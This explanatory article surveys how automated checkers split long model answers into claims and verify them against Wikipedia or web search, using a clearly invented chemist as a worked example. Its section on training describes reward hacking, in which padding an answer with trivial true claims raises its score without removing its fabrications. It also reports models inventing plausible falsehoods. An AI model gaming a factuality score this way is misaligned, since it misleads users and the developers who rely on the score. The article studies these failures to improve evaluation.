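# Automated detection of fabricated factual claims in long-form model answers

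## What a fabricated claim is and what a checker does

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write several paragraphs in answer to a short question. Most of the statements in such an answer may be true while a few are invented, such as a court case that never happened, a book that nobody wrote, or a wrong birthday that is precise to the day. Researchers usually call these inventions hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe them as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

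A fabricated claim is a specific factual statement that a model made up and that is false or has no basis. The term implies nothing about intent. It covers only verifiable claims, which are about an event or state that evidence could in principle confirm or refute, so it excludes advice, opinion and fiction. An automatic checker is a procedure that looks for fabricated claims in a finished answer and returns a score.

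"Hallucination" is a broader term than "fabricated claim". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a source document given to the model, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. Researchers also apply "extrinsic" to answers written without a source document, but they disagree about what to check those answers against. Kalai and colleagues use the training data or the outside world, while others use only the training data. Almost nobody outside a laboratory can search a model's training data, so most checkers use documents about the world.

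Kalai and colleagues trace fabrication to two causes. The first is statistical, because some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they predict that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The second is that most tests developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score on average.

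How often models fabricate depends heavily on the question. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid people to check biographies written by ChatGPT, and the checkers found support in Wikipedia for 58% of the claims. On the same kind of prompt, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% of its claims wrong without web access (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% wrong with it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). The graders and the evidence differ between 2023 and 2025, so the direction of the change means more than its size. Rates are higher on harder questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of several turns about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and the best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*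 (2026) reports that the newer model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged as wrong.

### An invented example

Maren Tolvik is an invented chemist, and the medal and the book below are invented too. Suppose, though, that she had lived, that good records of her life existed, and that a user asked a model for a short biography. The model writes:

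> Maren Tolvik was a Norwegian chemist, born in Bergen in 1908. She studied in Oslo and taught in Trondheim. She researched the corrosion of ships' hulls and won the Sørland Medal. She wrote the textbook *Iron in Cold Water* and died in Stavanger.

Those four sentences hold ten claims, seven true and three fabricated.

| No. | Claim | Against the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tolvik was Norwegian. | True |
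| 2 | Tolvik was a chemist. | True |
| 3 | Tolvik was born in Bergen. | True |
| 4 | Tolvik was born in 1908. | Fabricated (the year was 1911) |
| 5 | Tolvik studied in Oslo. | True |
| 6 | Tolvik taught in Trondheim. | True |
| 7 | Tolvik's research dealt with the corrosion of ships' hulls. | True |
| 8 | Tolvik won the Sørland Medal. | Fabricated (she won no medal) |
| 9 | Tolvik wrote the textbook *Iron in Cold Water*. | Fabricated (no such book exists) |
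| 10 | Tolvik died in Stavanger. | True |

### Why readers miss fabricated claims

A reader can't pick out the three fabrications by their wording. The wrong year appears where a year belongs, and the book has a title that a corrosion chemist might choose. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in a written exam, who tend to give specific answers such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". When they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, each plausible for a computer scientist, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. The real dissertation has another title and dates from 2001.

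Readers often miss fabricated claims, especially subtle ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a correct one, one with subtle fabrications worked into the correct text, and one with blatant fabrications. They asked 419 people to rate answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, readers caught 52.94% of the blatant fabrications and 28.56% of the subtle ones. Someone picking ratings at random would have caught 40%. Readers did worse than chance on the subtle fabrications because they tended to believe what they read. GPT-3.5 was asked to write these fabrications, and the ones that models produce unprompted may be easier or harder to spot.

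Showing readers evidence helps somewhat. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study with 560 people, found that unaided readers rated the accuracy of subtly fabricated answers 3.66 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 for true ones. When three search results appeared beside the answer, the average rating for fabricated answers fell to 3.37, still above the midpoint of the scale.

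The explanations and citations that come with an answer are a poor guide to whether it is true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but a citation is weak evidence until somebody checks the source. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web and cites what it finds, gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. Fan and colleagues give an example of a false claim with a real citation, which a reader would notice only by opening the cited paper. A model cited SimpleQA, an existing set of test questions, and wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA's creators had required answers that do not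 change over time.

### Why checkers grade claims

If Tolvik's biography is graded simply as right or wrong, any fabrication makes the whole answer wrong, so it gets the same grade as a biography with ten fabrications. Grading each sentence is hardly better here. Three of the four sentences contain a fabrication, so the biography scores 25% even though 70% of its claims are true.

In real ChatGPT answers, Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Some earlier researchers had labeled mixed sentences "partly supported", but graders applied the label inconsistently. Others required support for every part of a sentence, which hides differences in accuracy. Min and colleagues give a pair of biographies that both score zero under this rule, although evidence supports 66.7% of the claims in the first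 and 10.0% in the second. They instead used atomic claims, short statements that each carry a single piece of information, so that a grader can judge each one alone.

Whole-answer grades also depend on length. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error. An answer with 35 claims, roughly the length of ChatGPT's biographies in 2023, has about a 30% chance. Longer answers therefore get worse grades even when their claims are just as reliable.

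The choice of unit can even change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* measures several models both by claim and by response. It found that 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, but 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major error, against 20.6% for GPT-4o. The gaps are small, and the second measure leaves out minor errors, but o3 also made more claims per response and so had more chances to make an error. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example from a test of models writing bibliography entries. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got almost the same share of entries entirely right, 53.6% and 53.0%, but when each field (entry type, venue, volume and so on) was graded separately, Gemini scored 88.9% and Claude 80.4%. Most of the errors were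 missing fields rather than invented ones.

A drawback of grading by the claim is that it usually gives every claim the same weight, as Min and colleagues do, so a wrong birth year counts as much as a wrong profession. A reader who needs an answer with no errors, say for a court filing, also has good reason to care about the whole-answer figure.

### The steps of a checker

A checker splits the answer into claims, finds something to compare each claim with, judges the claim against it, and adds up the verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a typical checker. The model o3 lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, search the web, and mark each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong.

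Checkers differ most in the second step, and there are three common things to compare a claim with:

- **Documents.** The checker searches an evidence source, such as Wikipedia or the web, for passages about the claim. A page on Tolvik that gives her birth year as 1911 would expose claim 4.
- **Other samples.** The checker puts the same question to the model several more times. If every new biography has Tolvik born in Bergen but the year keeps changing, the year is suspect. Kalai's three birthdays show the idea.
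- **Answers to separate questions.** The checker asks the model, "Which medals did Maren Tolvik win?", preferably without showing it the biography, and compares the reply with what the biography claims.

Only the first method brings in information from outside the model. Even then, the verdict is whether a particular source supports the claim, which is not the same as whether the claim is true. For example, Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but human graders in the study by Min and colleagues marked that claim as unsupported because his Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the newspaper's page does.

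The judging step often relies on textual entailment. A passage entails a claim if someone who accepts the passage would normally conclude that the claim is true. "Tolvik, born in Bergen in 1911, taught in Trondheim" entails claim 6 and contradicts claim 4. It neither entails nor contradicts claim 8, because it doesn't mention medals. A checker can't tell from such a passage whether the medal is fabricated or real but obscure.

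The usual measure for adding up the results is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. If the checker makes no mistakes, Tolvik's biography scores 7 out of 10. Precision doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. Recall measures how much of what the answer should contain is there. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. If the Tolvik biography were cut down to "Maren Tolvik was a Norwegian chemist", it would have perfect precision and almost no recall.

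### From measuring to training

Developers can use a score that needs no human grader to train models as well as to compare finished ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs without human judges by having a model write eight answers to each prompt, then using a checker's scores to choose two of similar length that differed most in accuracy.

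Human ratings are the obvious alternative, but they can favor fabrication over refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mix of true answers, fabricated answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the true ones but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. A model trained on satisfaction alone would presumably learn to fabricate before it learned to abstain (decline or say that it does not know).

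The danger on the checker's side is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Adding ten true but pointless remarks about Norway to Tolvik's biography would raise its precision from 70% to 85% without removing any of the three fabrications. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by returning to a single score for the whole answer. Their reward is 1 if the verifier, the model that judges the answer, finds no contradiction anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. They still measured the results in long answers claim by claim.

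One question about checkers is how reliable they are. When OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its grader had extracted from ChatGPT conversations, they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader was often right in the cases where people disagreed with it. Another question is whether a model can safely be trained on a checker's verdicts, since training will favor any answer that scores well, including those the checker scores well by mistake.

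## Splitting an answer into claims

When a checker splits an answer into claims, no later step will test a claim it misses, and the verdict on a claim it misstates will apply to something that isn't in the answer.

An atomic claim has to carry only one piece of information and still make sense alone. These requirements conflict, since cutting a statement down often removes the words that make it clear. There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It splits into one claim for each state, but a splitter could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

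Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give a clearer point at which to stop splitting. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with all the modifiers, such as times and places, that help identify it. Their example of an event is that Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in California in 1993. This counts as one verifiable claim, even though the founding, the year and the place could each be a separate atomic claim. Song and colleagues call this a working definition rather than a formal one, and it fits some kinds of sentence poorly.

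### Hard cases

Pronouns are the easiest problem to fix. If a splitter extracts "His notable film credits include *The Game*" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, the claim can't be checked on its own until "His" is replaced with "Lanny Flaherty's".

Causal links are harder to split into claims. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. They could not decide whether the sentence describes one state, or an event and two states. A splitter can extract the victory and the reputation as two short claims, and evidence may support both without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation, which was the point of the sentence.

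Comparisons are similarly hard to split. Splitting "Tolvik published more papers than any other chemist in Trondheim" into a claim about Tolvik and a claim about the other chemists would lose the information about who published more.

A splitter may drop hedges. If an answer says that Tolvik may have studied in Oslo and the splitter writes "Tolvik studied in Oslo", the checker will test a stronger claim than the answer made. Metropolitansky and Larson rule this out by requiring entailment, meaning that if the answer is true, every claim taken from it must be true as well. But hardly any evidence could refute a claim that keeps a hedge like "may have studied".

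Some splits are needless. Song and colleagues describe a splitter that made four claims out of one statement about a museum. The claims were that Longwood House is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is among the best of its kind, and that it is among the best of its kind worldwide.

Because the claims overlap, a single statement counts several times in the score. Needless claims such as "Oslo is a place", like the pointless remarks about Norway, would raise the precision of Tolvik's biography without correcting anything in it.

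### Extracting everything: FActScore and SAFE

FActScore, which Min and colleagues built to check biographies, extracts every piece of information it can find. In their study with human graders, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, generated a list of atomic facts for each biography, and people revised it. A second group then marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The automatic version of FActScore skips the human revision.

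Graders can partly account for claims that depend on an earlier fabrication by labeling them "irrelevant". If Tolvik's biography also said that *Iron in Cold Water* went through five editions, that claim would be about a nonexistent book, and marking it as unsupported would count the same invention twice. The graders marked about 14% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies as irrelevant, either for this reason or because they had nothing to do with the person.

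Biographies suit this method because nearly every sentence states a fact about one named person. Other answers mix facts with advice, opinion and figures of speech. Song and colleagues give the example of an explanation that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. No search will find support for this comparison, so a checker that treats every statement as a claim to check can lower an answer's score for a harmless simile.

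Wei and colleagues designed SAFE in 2024 to cover more topics. According to Song and colleagues, it works in three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims, using FActScore's instructions with a short task description added.
2. The model rewrites each claim to replace vague references, so that "She won the Sørland Medal" becomes "Maren Tolvik won the Sørland Medal".
3. The model decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check.

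Song and colleagues found several faults in this design. The splitting step still extracts everything, because its instructions are almost the same as FActScore's. The relevance check sometimes throws out verifiable claims. The added steps are also slow and expensive. Processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and the fixed instructions for rewriting and relevance alone cost about $1.70. Wei and colleagues had also evaluated SAFE only on FActScore's biographies, so its performance on other kinds of text was unknown.

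### Extracting only verifiable claims: VeriScore

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to produce self-contained, verifiable claims in one step. It processes the answer one sentence at a time. The model receives the current sentence between two markers, along with up to three sentences before it and up to one after it. If the text answers a question, the model receives the question as well. It extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to fill in names and other missing details. It skips advice, fiction and opinion, and many sentences yield no claims.

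When the window reaches the third sentence of Tolvik's biography, the model can take her name from the first sentence and write "Maren Tolvik won the Sørland Medal" directly. If the biography ended with "Her patience is an example to us all", the model should extract nothing from that sentence.

The number of claims varies with the kind of text, as it should. In GPT-4's answers, Song and colleagues' method found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in responses to prompts that users had shared from ChatGPT conversations, and 0.03 in short stories.

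They then asked three people to compare VeriScore's lists with SAFE's for 120 texts of eight kinds, including biographies, history answers, stories and web pages. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of the 360 judgments, and only slightly in 19 of those. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts.

The raters had three main complaints about SAFE's lists:

- They included opinions and personal experiences, such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV".
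- They split statements too finely, as with Longwood House.
- They contained claims too trivial or vague to check, such as "3.2 is a number" and "*All My Sons* has key themes".

The comparison was biased toward VeriScore, though. To save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, the step most likely to remove such claims. They also told the raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what they had designed VeriScore to produce. The result shows that VeriScore's lists are cleaner, but it is weaker evidence that they are complete.

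### Claimify and tests of a good claim

Metropolitansky and Larson, at Microsoft Research, tested completeness directly and also built their own extractor, Claimify. It handles each sentence in three stages:

1. **Selection.** A model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. If only part of it does, the model rewrites the sentence to keep that part.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If a sentence says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, did each company do both, or one each? The model settles the matter if the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
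3. **Decomposition.** The model splits the sentence into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Claimify discarded only 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous, depending on the model. It can still miss ambiguity caused by missing information. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" has no ambiguous phrase, but no one can check it without knowing the period.

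Metropolitansky and Larson tested extractors for entailment, coverage and whether claims can be understood on their own. To measure coverage, a model divides each sentence into elements, labels each element verifiable or unverifiable, and checks whether the extracted claims include it. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements, two of them verifiable. An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" keeps the opinion but omits both numbers. A cruder test that checks only whether the extractor detected a fact in the sentence would pass this extractor.

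Their test of whether a claim stands alone is more unusual. They argue that people can't reliably tell by reading a claim whether it has enough context. Suppose John Smith supports government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim looks complete, but a search might find him opposing regulation of health care, and the checker would then reject a claim that was accurate in context. Other missing details do no harm, such as which court is meant in a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount in Bush's favor, since only one court did. So for each claim they had a model write a second version with all the missing context added, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. A claim usually passes if the added context doesn't change the verdict.

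They ran several extractors, all using GPT-4o, on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot.

| | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims in the entailment test | 22,786 | 7,420 | 12,406 |
| Claims that follow from the answer | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Verifiable elements captured | 87.4% | 56.1% | 87.6% |
| Unverifiable elements left out | 26.2% | 96.9% | 88.8% |
| Claims that pass the stand-alone test (Google) | 78.2% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

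VeriScore's clean lists turn out to have a price, because it missed 44% of the verifiable elements. A fabrication among them would never reach the verifier. SAFE captured far more of the verifiable material but let in most of the unverifiable material too. (Metropolitansky and Larson describe only SAFE's splitting and rewriting steps, so the relevance check probably played no part here either.)

Claimify did well on both counts, but its lead on the stand-alone test was small, and its advantage over VeriScore was not statistically significant when Bing replaced Google. The selection stage mattered most. Without it, a combined measure of coverage fell from 83.7 to 54.4. Removing disambiguation lowered that measure to 75.9 and made no significant difference to the stand-alone test. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the extractor and the tests, and they used a single set of answers, so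 an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. They checked samples of the automatic judgments by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels they reviewed.

### How large a claim should be

Small claims lose context, but a large claim can put correct and incorrect facts under one verdict. For example, a VeriScore-style extractor might combine Tolvik's birthplace and birth year into "Maren Tolvik was born in Bergen in 1908". The wrong year makes the whole claim false, so the correct birthplace isn't counted and precision drops from 70% to 67%. The verdict also doesn't show which part was wrong.

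Small claims are easier to judge consistently. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the same material, and the models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of whole sentences. Outside biographies, however, claims are often hard to shorten. Song and colleagues found that FActScore's biography claims averaged 7 words, while the claims they extracted from GPT-4's answers to general "explain this to me" questions averaged 12.

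Several groups proposed ways around the trade-off in 2026. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits a claim into a core statement and separate qualifiers. In its example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the core is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. The verifier receives the whole claim for context but marks the specific parts that are wrong. The core and each qualifier are scored as separate units, so a wrong date makes one unit out of three wrong instead of the whole claim.

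On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already graded, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to the human scores than VeriScore's were. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, the average error was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua and 9.0 for VeriScore. Part of this small gain may be because the human scores were based on counts of atomic facts, which are about the same size as the units TriQua counts.

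*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. The system keeps each checkable sentence whole and draws a graph of the people, things and dates in it, linking any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is compact and in one piece, a verifier judges the whole sentence. If the graph is stretched out or in separate parts, the verifier judges each connection. When the evidence is inconclusive, the system writes a new claim about that part of the sentence and searches again. The verifier always receives the full sentence as well, because the graph does not record negations or hedges.

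A third approach trains a model to split well. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, argue that the right claim size depends on the verifier, because a verifier may judge claims of one size better than another. Their small Llama model first finds the verifiable part of a sentence and adds missing context. It then lists the relationships that the claims must preserve, such as cause, comparison, negation and who said what, before writing the claims. These steps directly address several of the hard cases.

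Magomere and colleagues first trained the model on examples from a much larger one. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct formatting, for claims that another model judged to be well made, and for claims that led the verifier to the right verdict. The trained model wrote an average of 8.14 claims per text, compared with 22.92 for the same base model using FActScore's instructions. On a 100-point accuracy measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts, the trained model scored 71.75, while the base model scored 65.51 with FActScore's instructions and 69.76 with VeriScore's. Better instructions, without any training, therefore gave most of the gain over FActScore.

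The best size for a claim also depends on how the checker will test it. Bouchard and colleagues point out that "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is easy to look up but hard to turn into a useful question. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian and a writer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer.

### How reliable the splitting is

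Current models rarely distort plain factual text when they split it into claims. Two members of Bouchard's team checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They judged 409 of the claims (99.8%) faithful to the answer, though 13 of those (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense. The model missed only three claims. Each answer was a list of facts about a single subject, so the method would probably do worse on arguments or advice.

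The same answer can yield different claim lists, even when each list is faithful to it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Lists also differ between models. When Song and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's extraction, its claims matched GPT-4's word for word in 43.7% of 300 pairs. Many of these differences are probably harmless rewording, but merging two claims or dropping one changes the score even if every verdict is correct.

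Over many answers, such differences may partly cancel out. When Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, the two average scores differed by about 1.5 points out of 100, which was within the range expected by chance. A small difference between the scores of two single answers is less reliable than one between averages over many answers.

Amatya and colleagues also found non-claims and duplicates in VeriScore's lists of extracted claims. Two of the researchers independently examined 300 extracted items, and both judged the same 24 not to be claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, the extractor listed bare song titles such as "Come to Jesus", and the verifier marked them as supported. In another biography, "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" appeared twice with a trivial difference in wording, and both copies counted toward the score.

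### True claims that mislead

Even a perfect list of claims can miss a falsehood that the claims imply only when read together. Suppose a biography includes the sentences "In 1950 a fire destroyed the laboratory in Trondheim. A week later, Tolvik resigned." Most readers will conclude that she was to blame, or at least that the fire drove her out. If she had resigned to take a better job, both sentences could still be true and the answer would score 100%.

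Better splitting won't catch this. If the answer had said that Tolvik resigned *because of* the fire, a good extractor would keep the causal link and the verifier could reject it. Here the answer only implies the link. The entailment rule, which stops extractors from inventing claims, also stops them from adding this link, since both sentences could be true without it. Keeping whole sentences, as ElementCheck does, doesn't help when the implication comes from two sentences read together.

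Something similar happens by accident when splitting removes context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence calling Miller the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies. If the extracted claim is only that people have described Miller as an architect, a fact-checking system could find a John Miller who designs buildings and count the claim as supported. In their tests, 7.0% to 9.8% of claims had this kind of mismatch, depending on the extractor and search engine. There was evidence for both the short claim and the full version, but the evidence for the short claim did not support the full one.

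In another 6.5% to 8.2% of cases, the short claim passed and the full version failed. Some full versions may have failed only because evidence for a longer, more specific claim is harder to find. Even so, in each case a checker would have approved part of a statement without finding support for the whole.

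## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

To test the claim "Maren Tolvik won the Sørland Medal", a checker needs text that mentions Tolvik or the medal. It turns the claim into a search query, fetches the passages that match best, and gives them to the verifier along with the claim.

FActScore searches a stored copy of English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues split each article into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which describes a version of the checker that runs on open models, explains that the query combines the claim with the topic of the answer. Adding the topic helps when a claim doesn't name its subject. "She studied in Oslo" could be about thousands of people, but adding "Maren Tolvik" leads the query to the right passage. A retrieval program ranks the passages by how well they match the query, and the verifier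 receives the best five.

FActScore searches only the article about the person being described. This excludes articles about other people with the same name, but it would also make FActScore miss Zamfir Arbore's job at *Românul*, which only the newspaper's page mentions. Min and colleagues tried three retrieval programs, one that matches words and two that compare meanings, and found almost no difference between them, probably because a single article has few passages to choose from.

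### Four ways to reach a verdict

Min and colleagues compared four methods of judging a claim:

- **No context.** A model receives the claim and the question "True or False?" and answers from memory.
- **Retrieve, then ask.** The model receives the five passages, the claim and the same question. The verdict is whichever of the two words the model considers more probable. Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so for them a program looks for "True" or "False" in the reply.
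- **Masked-token probability.** A program hides each token of the claim in turn. A different kind of model, which fills in blanks by drawing on a reference text, estimates how likely the hidden token is. The claim counts as supported if the average probability is high enough.
- **Ensemble.** The claim counts as supported only if both retrieve-then-ask and masked-token probability support it.

If masking hides "1908" in "Maren Tolvik was born in 1908" and her article gives 1911, the model should assign 1908 a low probability. The method averages over the whole claim, so one wrong word lowers the average less in a long claim than in a short one.

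The table shows the factual precision that each method estimated for three sets of biographies, with a small LLaMA model answering the true-or-false questions.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human graders | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| No context | 49.6% | 50.5% | 36.8% |
| Retrieve, then ask | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Masked-token probability | 57.3% | 72.0% | 72.9% |
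| Ensemble | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Without evidence, the verifier ranked PerplexityAI last, although the human graders ranked it first. With retrieved passages, its estimate for PerplexityAI almost matched the human one, but it overestimated InstructGPT and ChatGPT and wrongly ranked ChatGPT first. One reason is that a model can fail to use the passages it is given. The LLaMA verifier answered "True" to the false claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" with or without evidence, apparently because of his name. The masked-token method rejected the claim based on a passage that calls Oboh a Canadian architect.

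The ensemble filters out such mistakes, but it also rejects more true claims because it requires two approvals, and it underestimated PerplexityAI's score by ten points. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out, so a close match in the table doesn't mean the individual verdicts were right.

A stronger verifier is less easily misled, so most of its remaining errors come from the evidence it is given. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave when checking claims against retrieved passages. In 70%, the passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, the model erred when irrelevant passages were included but judged the claim correctly when given only the relevant one. It misjudged the claim even with the relevant passage alone in just 3%. Five passages are often too few to establish that something is absent. For example, to reject the claim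 that Tolvik wrote *Iron in Cold Water*, a verifier would need a complete list of her books.

The choice of verifier still affects the estimated precision. When Lage and Ostermann had four open models judge the same ChatGPT biographies, the estimates ranged from 49.7% with Qwen to 78.4% with Olmo.

### Searching the web

Wikipedia is a suitable source for checking biographies of people who have an article there. *FactBench* (2024), which takes its test questions from real users' requests, points out that claims in answers to everyday requests may have no matching Wikipedia page. SAFE and VeriScore search Google instead.

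In SAFE, a model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, up to a set limit, usually five per claim. For the Sørland Medal, it might first search for Tolvik's name and the medal, find nothing, and then search for a list of winners. VeriScore simply uses the claim itself as the query and gives the verifier the title, link and snippet (the short extract shown under each link) of up to ten results. When Song and colleagues had people label these results, 35.6% of the top results either supported or contradicted the claim, compared with 13.3% of those in last place.

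Search snippets give a checker little evidence for judging a claim. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *FaStfact* that snippets averaged 24 words, while the pages they came from averaged about 7,000. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two errors that SAFE made as a result. SAFE rejected the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because no snippet stated it outright, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. It also accepted the claim that the film *City of God* received 50 Academy Award nominations, after five searches repeatedly returned the same misleading snippets. The paper uses these cases to show where its own checker does better, so they don't indicate how often such errors occur.

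### True, supported, contradicted and unsettled

A checker labels a claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled based on the passages it found, so another search can change the label even though the claim's truth stays the same.

Song and colleagues define the verdicts by dividing a claim into parts. The claim "Maren Tolvik was born in Bergen in 1908" has three parts: the birth, the place and the year.

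- A claim is **supported** if there is evidence for every part and no evidence against any part.
- It is **contradicted** if there is evidence against at least one part and none for that part.
- It is **inconclusive**, or unsettled, if for at least one part there is either no evidence at all or evidence on both sides.

These definitions overlap. Suppose the claim is that Tolvik was born in 1908 and won the Sørland Medal, and the search finds only a page that gives her birth year as 1911. The claim is contradicted because of the year and inconclusive because of the medal. The overlap is another reason to keep claims small.

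Real cases show how the three verdicts can differ from the truth. The Hibo Wardere and *Kick* cases come from Min and colleagues, the Angular case from Song and colleagues, and the smartphone case from Wan and colleagues.

| Claim | True? | Evidence | Relation to the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hibo Wardere published a memoir called *Cut*. | Yes | Wikipedia | Unsettled |
| The film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for new directors. | No, only one | A sentence in Wikipedia | Supported |
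| The film *Kick* won Nadiadwala one such award. | Yes | The same sentence | Contradicted |
| Google maintains Angular, a programming tool. | Yes | Search snippets | Unsettled |
| Google maintains Angular. | Yes | The full web page | Supported |
| The smartphone market grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. | No | Search snippets | Unsettled |
| The smartphone market grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. | No | Full web pages | Contradicted |

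Retrieved evidence can also both support and contradict a claim. The Wikipedia text about *Kick* includes a table that lists only one award, so a checker that retrieved both the table and the sentence about several awards would have evidence for and against the claim that there were several. Song and colleagues would call that claim inconclusive.

In the smartphone case, the snippets gave growth figures for only parts of the period, such as a forecast of 9.8% for 2015. A full page listed sales of 297 million phones in 2010 and 1,424 million in 2015. The verifier rejected the claim because growth had varied from 59% in one year to 14% in another. The claim is also false if it refers to average growth, which was about 37% a year.

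Papers about checkers often blur these distinctions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which adapts SAFE for experiments on how people judge AI answers, lists SAFE's verdicts as supported, irrelevant and unsupported. *FactBench* describes SAFE as labeling relevant claims either supported or refuted, but SAFE's verdict on Gasalla's plays shows that a claim can fail without any evidence against it.

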